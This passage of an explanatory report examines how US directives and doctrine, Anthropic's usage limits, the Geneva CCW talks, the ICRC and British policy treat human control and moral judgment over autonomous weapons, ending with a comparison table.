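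The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, since it includes a procedure for approving weapons that work without one. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) calls the policy highly restrictive. Developers must test the weapon realistically and protect it against hacking and loss of control, and the people responsible for it must be able to explain what it does. Several under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve its development. Defences supervised by a human on the loop, such as Phalanx, are exempt from that senior review if they attack only objects.

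All this concerns building a weapon more than using it. Horowitz told Schneider that separate guidance on the use of force, which military lawyers write to fit the law of war, keeps people involved on the battlefield. He also expects commanders to insist on reliable weapons because their own lives depend on them. That incentive is weaker when the people at risk are civilians far away.

Deveraux thinks the directive gives commanders too little guidance on when, where and how to use an approved autonomous weapon. He wants the Pentagon to certify the people who plan the weapon's missions, give them a checklist of restrictions, investigate every unintended attack and record mishaps in a shared database, as it does for aviation. If a certified staff had planned a lawful attack, he would consider that enough human judgment to launch it. The staff would then have acted as moral agents, but there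 might be no one able to call the weapon back.

The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump told the military and the national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to NDTV. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

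### AI that acts while people monitor

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack, without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report. According to the doctrine, "a human initiates actions" in current practice, but there may be future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Another passage suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

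When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and those passages are about the future.

But the assurance covers less than it seems to, partly because the official did not define a critical decision. If approving a list of 1,000 targets counts as one, a human is in the loop even when nobody has looked closely at most of the targets. And Phalanx has been able to select and hit incoming missiles by itself for decades, so the second claim is true only if the Pentagon does not count that kind of automation as AI.

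The doctrine also cautions that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and that the military must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight. It states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can set up the command without asking Congress first, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Army has already issued its own guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous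 fires" by the 2028 fiscal year.

Public accounts of the project describe no new rule about human control, but the project could still affect that control through how the Pentagon judges weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's two leaders wrote in October that "combat performance", along with competitions and exercises, would decide which systems the military expands and which it cuts. Combat exposes faults that tests miss, but commanders learn how many targets a weapon hit long before they learn how many of those were the wrong ones, if they ever do. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

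### Anthropic's limits

Besides the Pentagon's own rules, conditions set by the companies that sell it AI could restrict its weapons. Early in 2026 it had a dispute with one of these companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

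According to NDTV, Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. If the models become reliable enough, the first argument will no longer apply, but the argument for human control could still hold, because someone who believes only a moral agent may decide to kill will not be swayed by how well the machine performs.

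Horowitz told Schneider that the company was probably right about the limits of large language models. He considered the dispute needless because the Pentagon was not using such models to run autonomous weapons or discussing it. He also complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The phrase might or might not cover a ship's gun that a sailor supervises, or a drone that loses its link and then finishes attacking the target its pilot chose. A contract would need a definition closer to the directive's.

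The harder disagreement is about who should set the limits. The Pentagon can argue that an elected government, answerable to Congress and the courts, should decide how to fight within the law. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a military can't base its plans on a supplier that might forbid a use during a war.

Anthropic can reply that it knows better than its customers how its models fail, and that manufacturers often refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. "Any lawful purpose" is also a loose limit, because no law specifically forbids autonomous weapons and the president can order a new policy in 90 days. Horowitz acknowledges that his confidence in the existing safeguards depends on believing that the Pentagon will follow its rules.

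A company is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable but has no special authority to decide for a country when killing is justified. Its refusal protects people only until the military finds another supplier. An act of Congress would be better than a contract or a directive, since neither the company nor the Pentagon could change it alone.

In June, NDTV still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran, and mentioned no agreement on autonomous weapons. A ruling on the supply-chain label would not necessarily settle who may set limits on such weapons.

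### Two more years in Geneva

An international treaty would be harder for one government to rewrite. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion about autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), states told a group of government experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on the subject. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

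Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way. Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" the instrument and include "prohibitions and restrictions" in it. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

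Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold thinks states that want one will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The mandate doesn't rule out a treaty, but Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 as they could in 2026, so Løvold's forecast seems more likely.

States could negotiate a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states in an Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reports. A treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

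### "Control and human judgment"

The experts will build on a report they adopted by consensus in September. They define a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which quotes the full definition, Aurel Sari worries that the wording could cover a sensor or analysis software that only feeds data to a weapon.

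According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. A missile like Brimstone, which can find its own targets in one mode, might therefore meet the definition even when its crew uses another mode. He also distinguished, as the American directive does, between a specific group of targets that people have selected and a category within which the system chooses.

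ThePrint reported that a draft from March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By September delegates were calling it "control and human judgment". This requirement, as In den Bosch presented it, is meant to ensure that attacks comply with the law that applies in armed conflict. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the French delegate took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these systems, although the new word order might suggest that only the judgment has to be human.

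How closely people must exercise judgment and control is still open. Italy's delegate said that they could do so "directly or indirectly". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the experts adopted the report that this phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. In Turkey's reading, a weapon may also perform some functions on its own within limits a person has authorised. A commander who studied an area carefully and then launched a Harpy into it could argue that this was enough, although nobody could stop the weapon afterwards.

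Much was cut from the report to reach consensus. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explains that he deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

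The American position seems odd because the Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to be explainable. Perhaps the United States would accept this standard as a policy it can change, but not as an international commitment.

The report also no longer refers to ethical considerations. The remaining text calls for people to judge whether an attack is lawful, which is only part of a moral agent's work. Scharre's team in Afghanistan believed that the law would have let them shoot the girl with the goats, but they didn't because they thought it would be wrong.

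### What states and the Red Cross want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants far more than the experts agreed to. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

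The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, not a civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but states removed it.

The states that want a treaty mostly share these humanitarian concerns and add some of their own. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, that the technology is moving too fast for more discussion, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. It was one of seven countries that led a push to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Switzerland also wants binding rules but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments.

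At the same meeting, the United States praised the report's treatment of human judgment. It wants the experts to spend several more years on how existing law applies, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, while states voluntarily share their practices. A treaty that ignored these questions would be hard to apply, but experts can work on them during negotiations as well as before.

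Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the meeting that international law already covers these weapons and that they could do less harm than other weapons. The delegate also said that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. This would make human control a weak requirement, because a state that chooses its own form of control can hardly fail to comply. The claim about reducing harm resembles Heller's, but Heller would require a state to prove it before using the weapon.

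China told the meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention by consensus, but gave few details. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning a narrow class of weapons that met several criteria at once, including that nobody could terminate them after launch. The ban would not cover a weapon that someone could terminate after launch, even if the weapon chose which people to kill.

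### Britain's version

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This is firmer in one way than the American directive, which describes how to get approval for a weapon. But the involvement can come at different stages of a weapon's life, so British forces could satisfy the policy through design, testing and planning, without a person approving each strike.

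In its statement to the preparatory meeting in Geneva, Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not ask for a treaty.

### Fail-safe, moral agent or neither?

The table compares how far each text requires someone who can stop an attack that is going wrong, and someone who judges whether force is justified and is accountable for it.

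| Text | Whom it binds | Fail-safe | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US military, which can change it | In part: it requires safeguards but not always a person who can intervene | In part: the judgment may end at launch |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Guides US forces | Only where people monitor the system and can stop it | In part: commanders stay responsible |
| June memorandum and Project Agincourt | US officials | No, as far as is known | No, as far as is known |
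| Anthropic's limit | Customers who accept it | In part: a person can refuse before the attack | Yes |
| Geneva experts' report | Nobody | Not clearly | In part: legal judgment, possibly before launch |
| ICRC's proposals | Nobody | Yes | Yes, for attacks on people |
| British policy, 2022 | British forces | Not necessarily | In part: the involvement may come early |

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for a human fail-safe, with people who supervise a weapon and can intervene and switch it off in time. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would keep a human as the moral agent in every decision to attack a person. For a weapon that targets tanks, the ICRC would accept a human judgment made in advance, even though tanks have crews.

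Governments have agreed more readily that someone must exercise judgment than that someone must be able to stop the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment before launch without reducing the weapon's speed or range. An operator can intervene only if the communication link survives jamming and the weapon is slow enough to stop, and armies are buying autonomous weapons largely to avoid these two constraints.
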